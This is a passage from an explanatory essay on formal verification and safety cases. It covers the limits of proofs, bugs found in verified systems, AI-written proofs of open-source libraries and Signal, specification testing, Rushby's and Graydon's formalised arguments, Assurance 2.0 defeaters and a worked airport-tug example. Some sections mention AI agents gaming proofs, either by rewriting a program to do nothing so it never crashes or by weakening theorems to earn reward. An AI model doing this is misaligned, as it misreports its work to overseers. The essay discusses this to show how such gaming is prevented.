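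Brian Cantwell Smith made a related argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Designers build a computer system around a model of the part of the world it deals with, and every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, and both are written in terms of the model. But the computer acts in the world itself, including the parts the designers left out. No proof covers the relation between the model and the world, so a system proved correct can still do the wrong thing. Smith's example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought of when they specified the system.

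Fetzer's doubt is about the machine that runs the program, while Smith's is mostly about the machine's surroundings. In the tug's case, Fetzer would ask whether the chip executes the braking code as the model predicts, and Smith would ask what the model of the apron leaves out, such as bends and slopes.

Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters and several good replies, which Barwise (1989) describes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) argued that engineers can follow a program down to its logic gates, where the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. They said that anyone who denies that the description is useful also has to give up physical science. They claimed only that verification gives highly accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty. Dobson and Randell thought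 that the proponents of verification had oversold it, but that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program works with people's reasons for believing that it works. In their view, a proof is a reason for believing that a program works, and it shows that certain kinds of error are absent.

Barwise saw program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is informative about a real object to the extent that the model fits the object. The fit usually can't be proved, but there can be good evidence for it, and he thought the models of computers were better than most models. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models. DARPA's overstatement about the helicopter trial seems to be an example. Fetzer later insisted in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the disagreement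 looks much smaller than it did in the letters.

*Fetzer*, a message on a mailing list about system safety, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can ever verify a real program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that requires nothing. The message adds that people must also check whether the specification is right.

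Fetzer's argument does little to undermine a safety case. Premises 2 to 4 are roughly right, but a safety case doesn't need premise 1. The tug's case has to give good reasons to believe that the brakes will engage in time, and it can do so by combining a theorem with measurements of the brakes. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, takes a similar view of security proofs, which typically assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption. He writes that every such assumption "needs to be addressed somehow", though not necessarily by formal verification.

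### Proofs as social objects

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised an older objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, explain it to each other, use the result and sometimes find a mistake. They thought proofs about programs would never go through this process, because there are too many programs, the proofs are long and boring, and hardly anyone wants to read them. They concluded that such proofs could not earn the same confidence.

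Fetzer disagreed with them about what a proof is. He thought most published proofs in mathematics are sketches, and that the social process determines which sketches a mathematician could expand into a formal proof. In another message titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) considers the three authors "pretty accurate" on how mathematicians' proofs differ from the ones that program verification needs.

Proof assistants have since resolved much of this objection. A kernel checks every step, however long the proof is, so people can have confidence in a proof that no one has read.

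But people still have to read the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is fairly easy to read because it is short and mathematicians have known it for more than 160 years. A theorem about software can take thousands of lines of definitions to state, written for one project and perhaps read by only a few people. The worry about unread proofs therefore applies today mainly to unread specifications. Programmers may not understand the code either. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI agents now write programs nobody fully understands, and sees this as a reason for the new interest in verification.

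### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each prototype stores data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the servers stay consistent in some precise sense. The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the systems with simulated network and disk faults. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, although the team looked for protocol bugs in particular.

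Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server treated whatever one call to the operating system returned as a client's whole request. When a request arrived in pieces, the server tried to interpret a fragment and crashed. Chapar's protocol depended on a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If a packet arrived twice, a server applied the old update again and could overwrite newer data. The verified code in both systems was correct for the network in its model, but the real network behaved differently, so these bugs were examples of the model gap.

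Two bugs were in specifications. For example, IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The other three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools report success for an incorrect program, so they belong to the checking gap.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few for reliable percentages, and the study left out bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware. Still, the result is encouraging for verification, because mature distributed systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. It is also useful to reviewers, because the faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs trusted, and the team's testing tool for those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

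CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in compilers such as GCC and LLVM. In CompCert, they found errors in an early stage that had no proof at the time. They also found that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that did not exist. In the verified stages, they found none of the optimisation bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time testing the newest version and found no case where it produced wrong code.

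Newer projects have had similar problems. The proof of lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents built, did not cover Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing the library with random inputs and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime.

### Claude's proofs about open-source libraries

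In the Anthropic study of 123 open-source libraries, a collaboration with the company Theorem, the researchers started from fuzz tests instead of writing specifications by hand. Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Many open-source projects already have them for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service. Each test needs a harness, a short program that passes the random inputs to the library. The researchers turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems.

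Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure. A compiler first turns the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks, called sanitizers, that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something that the C language leaves undefined. Another tool combines the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem:

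for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.

This has to hold for every response from the operating system and every memory layout the model allows. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the changed program, and Claude tries to prove that one. An agent could cheat by changing the program so that it does nothing and never crashes, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. The researchers therefore penalised changes, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change.

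Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at around 180 million. A reviewer can accept the result without reading the proofs, but has to trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer it runs on.

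The method so far works only for RISC-V programs with a single thread and no separately loaded libraries. Most phones and laptops have Arm or x86 processors, so their users run a different compiled program from the one in the theorem. The method also uses a lot of AI computation, partly because Claude cannot yet reuse a proof when two programs contain the same library.

The specification gap is a bigger problem. A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order, and the theorem covers only those calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data from a buffer. Its harness opens the buffer, reads once and closes it, and the program never crashes. But another program might open a 64-byte buffer and read 40 bytes twice. The second read should return the remaining 24 bytes, but the library compares the request with the size of the whole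 buffer, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem about the harness is still true, even though this legal use of the library causes a memory error.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and found that the original harness used, on average, 22.1% of a library's public functions. For cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, it used 6.5%. With the help of AI agents, the researchers wrote new harnesses that can call functions in any order the library allows. These used 89.3% of the public functions on average. Testing with them exposed new bugs, but nobody has yet proved that the new harnesses never crash. Such proofs will be harder because Claude would have to find an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls, such as "the reading position is never past the end of the buffer", instead of following one fixed sequence.

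Even a proof covering every legal use would not show that the library returns the right answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules of how a program should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and fails when the result differs from the original, a proof that it never fails is also a theorem about correctness. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib compression format, which is a much stronger statement than the absence of crashes.

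### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind set out to prove more ambitious properties of the encrypted messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced the work in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* on 10 November. Their system, AlphaProof Code, uses AI agents to write proofs in Lean. Its theorems concern message secrecy as well as crashes.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs have about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The trusted lines contain the security specifications and a model of the Arm instructions in the compiled program. Reviewing them is a lot of work but possible, whereas nobody could realistically review millions of lines.

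The agents analysed a small command-line program that contains Signal's own library and uses it to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. One group of proofs covers the confidentiality and authenticity of messages against attackers with ordinary computers, assuming that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. Under the same assumption, these proofs also cover what happens if an attacker steals a user's keys. Earlier messages should stay secret, and later ones should become secret again once the keys have changed. A separate proof shows that the initial key exchange would stay secret from an attacker with a quantum computer. It uses a more abstract, symbolic model, which treats cryptographic operations as perfect black boxes.

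The work took four weeks and did not cover the whole library. It excluded key generation, and predictable keys would ruin the secrecy of any messaging app. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

Google DeepMind also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each version violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is good evidence that the specification distinguishes secure programs from insecure ones, at least for those two bugs. But it may miss a kind of error that nobody has noticed before, and a specification with that flaw would still pass this test.

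### What proofs of compiled code change

Both projects proved theorems about the machine instructions that a processor runs, which narrows the model gap. A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and ordinary compilers have bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes how an AI agent took known errors in LLVM, the software behind many compilers, and searched for valid Rust programs that trigger them. In the confirmed cases, a correct program returned a wrong result after ordinary compilation, even though a proof about its Rust code would still have been true.

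A proof about the compiled program also works for any programming language, including handwritten instructions. The security company Zellic is extending the approach to x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that the approach greatly reduces what people have to trust, because one model of the processor can replace models of many languages and their compilers. However, x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V instructions. The model gap also remains, because the processor and operating system can still behave differently from their models.

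The specification gap does not shrink. If the sorting specification requires only ordered output, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, whether the program is in Rust, C or machine code. Proofs that are easier to produce may even make this gap more dangerous. An agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem, and people may see the word "verified" without asking what the theorem covers.

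AI-written specifications already have such problems. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The translations compiled 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, AI-written program specifications accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and the AI models judging them missed a quarter of the failures.

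### Ways to test a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention that exists only in people's heads, but there are several ways to find mistakes.

The simplest is to try examples, including wrong ones. Let P(x) be the condition that a specification puts on the input x, and Q(x, y) the condition it puts on the output y. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a method that takes inputs with known correct outputs and then alters the outputs. The implication

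P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

should be true for every correct pair and false for every altered one. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct sorted output is [1, 2, 3], and we could alter it to [], [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] or [3, 1, 2]. The specification that requires only ordered output rejects just the last of these, so it scores 25%. If we also require the output to have the same elements as the input, it rejects all four. *SpecRL* (2026) uses this kind of score as a reward for training AI models to write better specifications.

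The method can misjudge a specification. If a task has several right answers, altering one may produce another, as when the two passengers called Smith swap places, and the test then counts a good specification as bad. The score also depends on which wrong outputs somebody thought to try.

A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of an AI-written specification for a program that should swap upper and lower case and leave other characters unchanged. For a lower-case letter, the specification requires only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. It requires nothing of the result for a capital letter. It also excludes inputs such as "+", which the program handles correctly. The verifier accepted the specification without errors.

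Reviewers should also check that a theorem's assumptions can all be true together. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translator that received a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. A reviewer can catch this by asking for one concrete case that meets every assumption. For the braking theorem, v = 4 m/s, t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and an obstacle 7 metres away meets them all.

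Software can automate part of this review. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes checking that the conditions in a proof refer to something defined in the specification. This check catches proofs that have no connection to the specification, but it would pass a condition that is true of everything.

Another approach is to have two people or AI agents formalise the same text independently and compare the results, as in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026). *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares versions written in different formal languages. A disagreement can expose an ambiguity in the text, but someone still has to ask the user which reading is right. Agreement is weaker evidence if both agents learned from similar data, because they may misread the text in the same way.

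Engineers can also prove that a specification has consequences they care about, as the seL4 researchers did with their integrity theorem.

Testing helps with the model gap too. If engineers can run the formal model, they can give it and the real program the same random inputs and look for differences. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed the compiled checker with about 64 million altered inputs, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. They note that fuzzing "cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts".

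All these methods reduce the human judgement that a specification needs, but someone still has to read the specification. Lim and colleagues decided not to write new harnesses for OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic. Each has more than 2,000 public functions, and the researchers thought a harness covering all of a library's functions would be too large to review properly.

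## Writing the safety argument itself in formal logic

The proofs about seL4, zlib and Signal are about programs. Some researchers want to formalise the safety argument as well, so that a computer can check whether the top claim follows from the claims below it. A safety case for a real system is very large, and human reviewers may not check its logic reliably. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, imagines changing a sound safety case slightly so that it is no longer sound, and asks how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice.

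He admits that he doesn't know how often real safety cases contain faulty logic. But in his own work on formal verification, theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had considered beyond doubt.

### Rushby's formalisation

Rushby works with a short example by Michael Holloway, in which a control system is acceptably safe because its developers have dealt with every hazard they identified. Let c be the safety claim, s the system and e the context in which people use it. The formal version has four main symbols:

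- appropriate(c, s, e) means that c is the right claim to make about s in e.
- allhazards(c, s, e) is the set of all hazards relevant to the claim.
- handles(s, h) means that the system eliminates hazard h or mitigates it enough.
- safe(c, s, e) means that the system is acceptably safe.

An axiom joins them:

appropriate(c, s, e) ∧ (∀h ∈ allhazards(c, s, e): handles(s, h)) ⇒ safe(c, s, e).

If the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard in the set, then the system is safe. The prover treats the symbols as "uninterpreted" labels, so it can use only what the axioms state about them.

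Facts about a real system enter through documents. No prover can judge whether a hazard analysis was thorough, so Rushby adds a predicate, good_doc, which records that people have judged a document adequate. For the tug, we could write:

good_doc(hazard_report) ⇒ allhazards(c, tug, apron) = {weak brakes, late readings, missed obstacles}.

Once the reviewers are satisfied with the report, they add good_doc(hazard_report) as an axiom, and the prover can derive that the hazards listed in the report are the tug's only hazards. Similar axioms connect other reports to the claims they support, such as the brake test report to handles(tug, weak brakes). Variants of good_doc can record the developers' and reviewers' judgements separately.

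The argument that a system handles a hazard can have steps of its own. One of Holloway's hazards could be catastrophic, so its probability must not exceed one in a million per year. Rushby's rule for mitigation has two conditions. A fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, must put the probability within that limit. The developers must also have written the software with the rigour that the hazard's severity requires. Each condition again depends on a document that somebody has approved.

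PVS, a proof assistant from Rushby's employer SRI, checks the whole example in seconds and lists the axioms the proof used. For the tug, the list would include five good_doc judgements: one for the choice of claim, one for the hazard report and one for each of the three hazards. If the team adds a fourth hazard to the set without showing that the tug handles it, the proof fails.

People still have to decide whether the documents deserve approval and whether the axioms are true. The axiom about hazards, for instance, covers them one at a time. A slightly late distance reading and slightly weak brakes may each be harmless alone, but the tug could hit a truck if both happen at once.

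Rushby also considered starting from a set of all possible hazards and picking out the real ones. He decided against it because it would suggest that an objective list of potential hazards exists. He left the set inside allhazards, where it is plainly the result of human judgement.

In classical logic, adding an axiom never removes a theorem, which is awkward for a safety argument. Suppose a worker reports that the tug has rolled down a slope, and an engineer adds an axiom that rolling away is a hazard. This contradicts the axioms that limit the hazards to the original three. Since anything follows from a contradiction, PVS can still prove that the tug is safe. To block that proof, the engineer also has to withdraw the approval of the hazard report.

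### What "formal" means, and what a checker misses

Patrick Graydon thought that researchers were proposing such methods without showing that anyone needed them. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, distinguishes three things that people mean by a formal argument:

- Syntax: rules specify which kinds of node may connect to which.
- Symbols: the author writes "¬on_ground ⇒ ¬reversers_enabled" instead of "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground".
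- Deduction: the premises guarantee the conclusion.

An argument can be formal because it follows rules of syntax, because it is written in symbols, or because it is deductive, and it can be formal in one of these senses but not another. GSN has rules of syntax, but its nodes contain ordinary English. "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" is deductive but uses no symbols. Rushby's version of Holloway's argument is formal in all three senses.

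Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety and security arguments, shortlisted 72 papers and selected 20. Some of the 20 formalised only the syntax of diagrams, some generated arguments from proofs about code, and others translated the claims themselves into logic. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument. None of the 20 supported a claimed benefit with substantial evidence. In Graydon's view, only Rushby candidly treated the benefit as a hypothesis that needed experiments.

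A checker can find formal fallacies, which are mistakes in the form of an argument, such as using the conclusion as a premise, but not mistakes that depend on meaning. In Graydon's example, a logic program is given the premises that the fictional Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and it concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees immediately that the two premises use "bank" with different meanings.

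The kinds of mistakes in safety arguments therefore matter a great deal. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a review of three safety arguments. The table shows how many flaws of each kind they found, as Graydon reports, and why he thinks a proof checker could miss them.

| Flaw | Number found | How it could survive a proof check |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author can state as an axiom that unsuitable evidence supports the claim |
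| Misleading or ambiguous language | 10 | The English definition of a symbol can be ambiguous |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker has no information about which evidence is essential |
| Red herring | 5 | An axiom can connect an irrelevant premise to the claim |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The author can state the generalisation as a rule |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | An axiom can assert that the conclusion follows |
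| Assuming the whole has a property because its parts do | 2 | The checker has no information about how real parts interact |

None of these 45 flaws was strictly a formal fallacy. The review is good evidence that safety arguments can contain many mistakes, but little evidence that a prover would find them. Human review was not fully reliable either, since two reviewers each missed some flaws that the other found. The sample was also small, with only three arguments, which Rushby calls small examples.

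A defender of formalisation could reply that writing an assumption as an axiom makes it easier to notice. Graydon's own example is an axiom that code which has passed review and unit tests will meet its deadlines. Unit tests are poor evidence about deadlines, and a reviewer might well notice this when the assumption is on its own line but miss it in a paragraph of prose. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people read, so only an experiment could establish it.

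### Readers, cost and relocated doubt

Graydon worries that many of the people who need a safety case would not understand one written in formal logic. Operators consult the safety case before they change a procedure, and managers and mechanical engineers have to understand how the design controls risk. Many of them have never studied logic. If they misunderstand the argument and make more mistakes as a result, formalisation could make a system less safe.

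*Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) treats reasoning and communication as two purposes of a safety case, and Rushby had already written in 2010 that he did not want to replace GSN. Engineers would keep the readable diagram and use the prover to check its logic. This answers much of the objection, but it creates two versions of the argument, and someone has to make sure they still mean the same thing as they change.

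Translation also takes time. Rushby responds that safety arguments are large but logically simple, so a prover can check them without help, and experts can spend their time on the evidence. It is unclear from this whether the experts would save more time than the translators spend. Graydon suggested timing volunteers as they formalise an argument. To find out how much work a checker would save, he also proposed asking one group of reviewers to look only for informal fallacies and another to look for both informal and formal ones. AI models have probably made translation much faster since then, but a person still has to check that the result is faithful.

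Graydon also objects that making a step deductive only moves the uncertainty. Instead of doubting the step, reviewers have to doubt the premise that the hazard list is complete, as with assumption A1 in the tug's diagram.

The proponents agree, and they want to move the uncertainty out of the reasoning steps and into the premises. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that deductive steps leave doubts with "nowhere to hide". Deductive steps do not make the list more complete, but they make reviewers more likely to ask whether it is. The proponents seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

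Graydon's objection to reviewing premises separately is harder to address. Rushby hoped that once a prover had checked the logic, experts could review each piece of evidence on its own. But suppose a report correctly states that the brake controller responds within 0.5 seconds, and the engineers measured this on a computer running nothing else. A reviewer would find the problem only by noticing that the argument applies this figure to a computer that also runs the neural network.

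### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, developed Assurance 2.0 with Rushby. The method keeps claims in ordinary English but requires the argument to have the structure of a proof. Each step that derives a claim from other claims has the form

side-claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ ⇒ parent claim.

A side-claim is whatever must be true for the subclaims to guarantee the parent claim. For the tug, the subclaims are that it handles each listed hazard. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the side-claim for such a step must cover hazards in combination as well as individually. The team might support it with evidence that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. If they have not got that far, they can write "something missing here" as an unsupported side-claim, so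 that nobody forgets the gap.

The method also separates what was measured from what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Because the figures came only from planes that had survived, they showed that a plane could survive heavy damage to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage. In the tug's case, the measurement is "the tug stopped within the required distance in 200 tests". The useful claim is "the brakes guarantee 2 m/s² on this apron", and reaching it requires an argument about wet concrete and worn pads.

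An Assurance 2.0 argument is valid if it has a single top claim and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that somebody has explicitly accepted. Software can check validity. A valid argument is sound if people also judge that each step and each piece of evidence supports its claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* connects this idea to a problem in epistemology about people who have some justification for a belief but are right only by luck. Suppose an engineer trusts the tug's brakes because of a test report that, through a filing mistake, describes another vehicle. The brakes happen to be good, so the belief is true. But the engineer would abandon the argument on learning about the mistake, so it is not indefeasible. Rushby offers indefeasibility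 as a standard for justification, because guaranteeing truth would require omniscience.

An indefeasible argument therefore has no unanswered defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a test in which the tug fails to stop in time. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not adequately support the claim, for example because all the tests took place on dry concrete.

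Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out rules for working out how a defeater affects the rest of an argument. Each claim is true, false or unsupported:

- A parent claim is true if its side-claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
- A defeater that the team has refuted has no effect.
- Any other defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported, even if nobody has investigated it yet and however much evidence the claim has.

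An unsupported claim makes its parent unsupported, and so on up to the top claim. The rules do not make the parent false, because that inference would be a fallacy. Suppose the argument says that the tug is safe if the hazard list is complete and the tug handles everything on it. An incomplete list would not prove the tug unsafe, because the tug might handle the missing hazard anyway.

### Checking meaning with logic programming

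Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, try to automate some of the judgements about meaning. Whoever writes the safety case records the object, property and environment in each statement. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", for example, the object is ArduCopter, which is open-source drone software, and the property is "fit for purpose". A tool then turns the evidence into facts and the argument's steps into if-then rules, and a reasoning program called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim from them.

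If s(CASP) cannot derive the claim, it can produce an explanation that lists the unresolved defeaters. It also avoids the problem with PVS and the new hazard because its logic is non-monotonic, meaning new information can remove an earlier conclusion. When an engineer adds a defeater, s(CASP) can no longer derive the top claim.

The researchers also wrote rules about the content of the ArduCopter case. One kind of rule finds contradictions, such as a component that has both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". Another specifies what a claim needs. For instance, a claim that testing conforms to DO-178C requires evidence that the tests cover the requirements, pass, and exercise the code's structure. A completeness rule requires every assessment of the drone to be finished, and s(CASP) flagged a security assessment that the case did not describe as finished.

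These rules could catch some of the flaws in Greenwell's review, especially missing evidence. They could also catch the misleading response time, if the author recorded that the measurement came from an otherwise idle computer and someone wrote a rule against mixing the two environments. But an expert has to foresee each problem to write a rule for it. If an author enters a river bank and a financial bank as the same kind of object, s(CASP) will also conclude that Desert Bank is next to a river.

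Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases for aviation and nuclear power. They do not report how many more flaws reviewers found with the tool than without it, or how much time it saved. They also used language models to extract objects and properties from English text, but this support was still limited in 2024.

### A valid argument with an incomplete hazard list

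Suppose a team has good evidence that its tug handles weak brakes, late readings and missed obstacles, and a hazard report that lists only these three. The reviewers approve all the documents. PVS proves that the tug is safe. The Assurance 2.0 argument is valid because the side-claim about the list cites the hazard report and every other branch also ends in evidence.

A completeness rule in s(CASP) would confirm that the tug handles every hazard in the set. But whoever writes the safety case has to define that set in advance, and rolling away is not in it. The tug passes every automated check and still rolls into the truck when a worker switches it off on a slope.

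Assurance 2.0 can prevent this only if somebody questions the list before the accident. A reviewer might attach a defeater to the side-claim, stating that the list omits hazards that arise when the computer is off. The side-claim and the top claim then both become unsupported. Even a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here", has this effect until someone investigates it. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar example about a newly installed light. The bulb, switch and wiring all work, but one of them may soon fail. This doubt is a defeater, so the argument has to cover the future as well.

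The tug's team could fit a parking brake that engages whenever the power is off, add "rolling away" to the list, and test the brake on a slope. They could then refute the defeater and keep it in the file as commentary. Not everyone thinks reviewers should see this history. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who says an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate".

The team also needs to know when to stop looking for defeaters. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that a case loses its indefeasibility when there may be doubts its authors do not know about. Read literally, this would rule out any case that relies on a hazard list, since there may always be a hazard nobody has thought of. More realistically, their 2024 paper requires confidence that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".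 *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to put a number on confidence in an argument. Indefeasibility is probably most useful as a reason to keep searching for defeaters, because a reviewer cannot independently verify that a case has achieved it.

A separate team can search for defeaters by writing a countercase, which argues that the tug is unsafe. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed and has no reason to favour the original list. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The paper recommends addressing the most significant defeaters first, partly because new threats may come to light after deployment.

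A team could still fill its file with defeaters that are easy to refute, which would make the case look more thorough than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that teams record why they raised or dismissed each one and what they assumed. Suppose the tug's team had considered that it might roll away but dismissed this because the apron at their first airport was flat. If they had recorded that assumption, a reviewer would know to reopen the question when the manufacturer sold the tug to an airport with a sloped apron.

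## Attaching proofs to the claims of a safety case

When a theorem about a model is used as evidence for a claim about a real system, such as a tug, someone has to show that the theorem supports the claim.

### The four parts of a link

A complete link between a claim and a proof has four parts:

- a claim about the real system, in ordinary language
- a theorem with a machine-checked proof, which the team says expresses the claim
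- an argument that the theorem really does express the claim
- a further claim about the real system for each proof assumption, with its own evidence

Suppose the theorem has the form A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⇒ P, where each Aᵢ is a proof assumption. Let c be the claim in the safety case. Let f be the claim that c is true if P is, and let aᵢ be the claim that Aᵢ holds for the real system. Given the theorem, the step in the safety case is

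f ∧ a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ ⇒ c.

Anyone who accepts f and every aᵢ must also accept c. In Assurance 2.0, f would be a side-claim. The computer checks the theorem, but people have to judge whether f and every aᵢ are true.

A team also has to find all of a proof's assumptions. Some appear in the theorem as hypotheses, which a proof assistant can list. Others are built into the model. For example, seL4's model doesn't include time, so no seL4 theorem has the hypothesis "programs cannot measure time". A team that copied only the theorem's stated hypotheses would miss this assumption.

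*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar structure called the formalisation pattern. It divides "the system meets the requirement" into three claims: the formal model is valid, the formal requirement captures the original one, and the model satisfies the formal requirement. Proof can establish only the last claim. The pattern puts all the assumptions about the system under "the model is valid", which is too broad for any single piece of evidence to support. A separate claim for each assumption is more useful, because a test can show where a camera writes its images but can't show that a model of a whole computer is valid.

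*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) makes a related distinction between a checker being sound and a formalisation being faithful to the requirement. An engineer's approval of a formalisation is a recorded decision, not a proof. Tan applied the method to the design of an aircraft wing spar. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate, so the procedure referred the decision to an engineer. A safety case should treat theorems the same way when the evidence for an assumption is weak.

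### A worked link for the tug

Suppose the tug's safety case contains the claim "The vision software cannot alter the brake command." As written, this is false. The vision software is there to alter the brake command: if it reports an obstacle at 3 metres instead of 40, the controller brakes. The team has to rewrite the claim before looking for a theorem:

"The vision software cannot write to the brake controller's code or data, or to the brakes' control register. It can influence the controller only by sending it messages."

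The theorem is seL4's integrity theorem, which says that a running component changes nothing that the access policy gives it no authority to modify. The tug's policy has two entries:

- The vision software may read and write its own memory, use the camera and send messages on one channel.
- The brake controller may read and write its own memory, read the wheel-speed sensor, write to the brakes' control register and receive messages on that channel.

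The policy forbids everything else. Let x be any part of the controller's code or data, apart from the buffer for incoming messages, or the brakes' control register. The vision software has no authority to modify x, and the reasoning goes as follows:

1. When the tug starts, the capabilities in the kernel match the policy.
2. If they match before a step, the authority confinement theorem guarantees that they match after it. So they match at every step.
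3. Whenever the vision software takes a step from state s to state s′, the integrity theorem gives x(s′) = x(s).
4. So the vision software never changes x, however long it runs.
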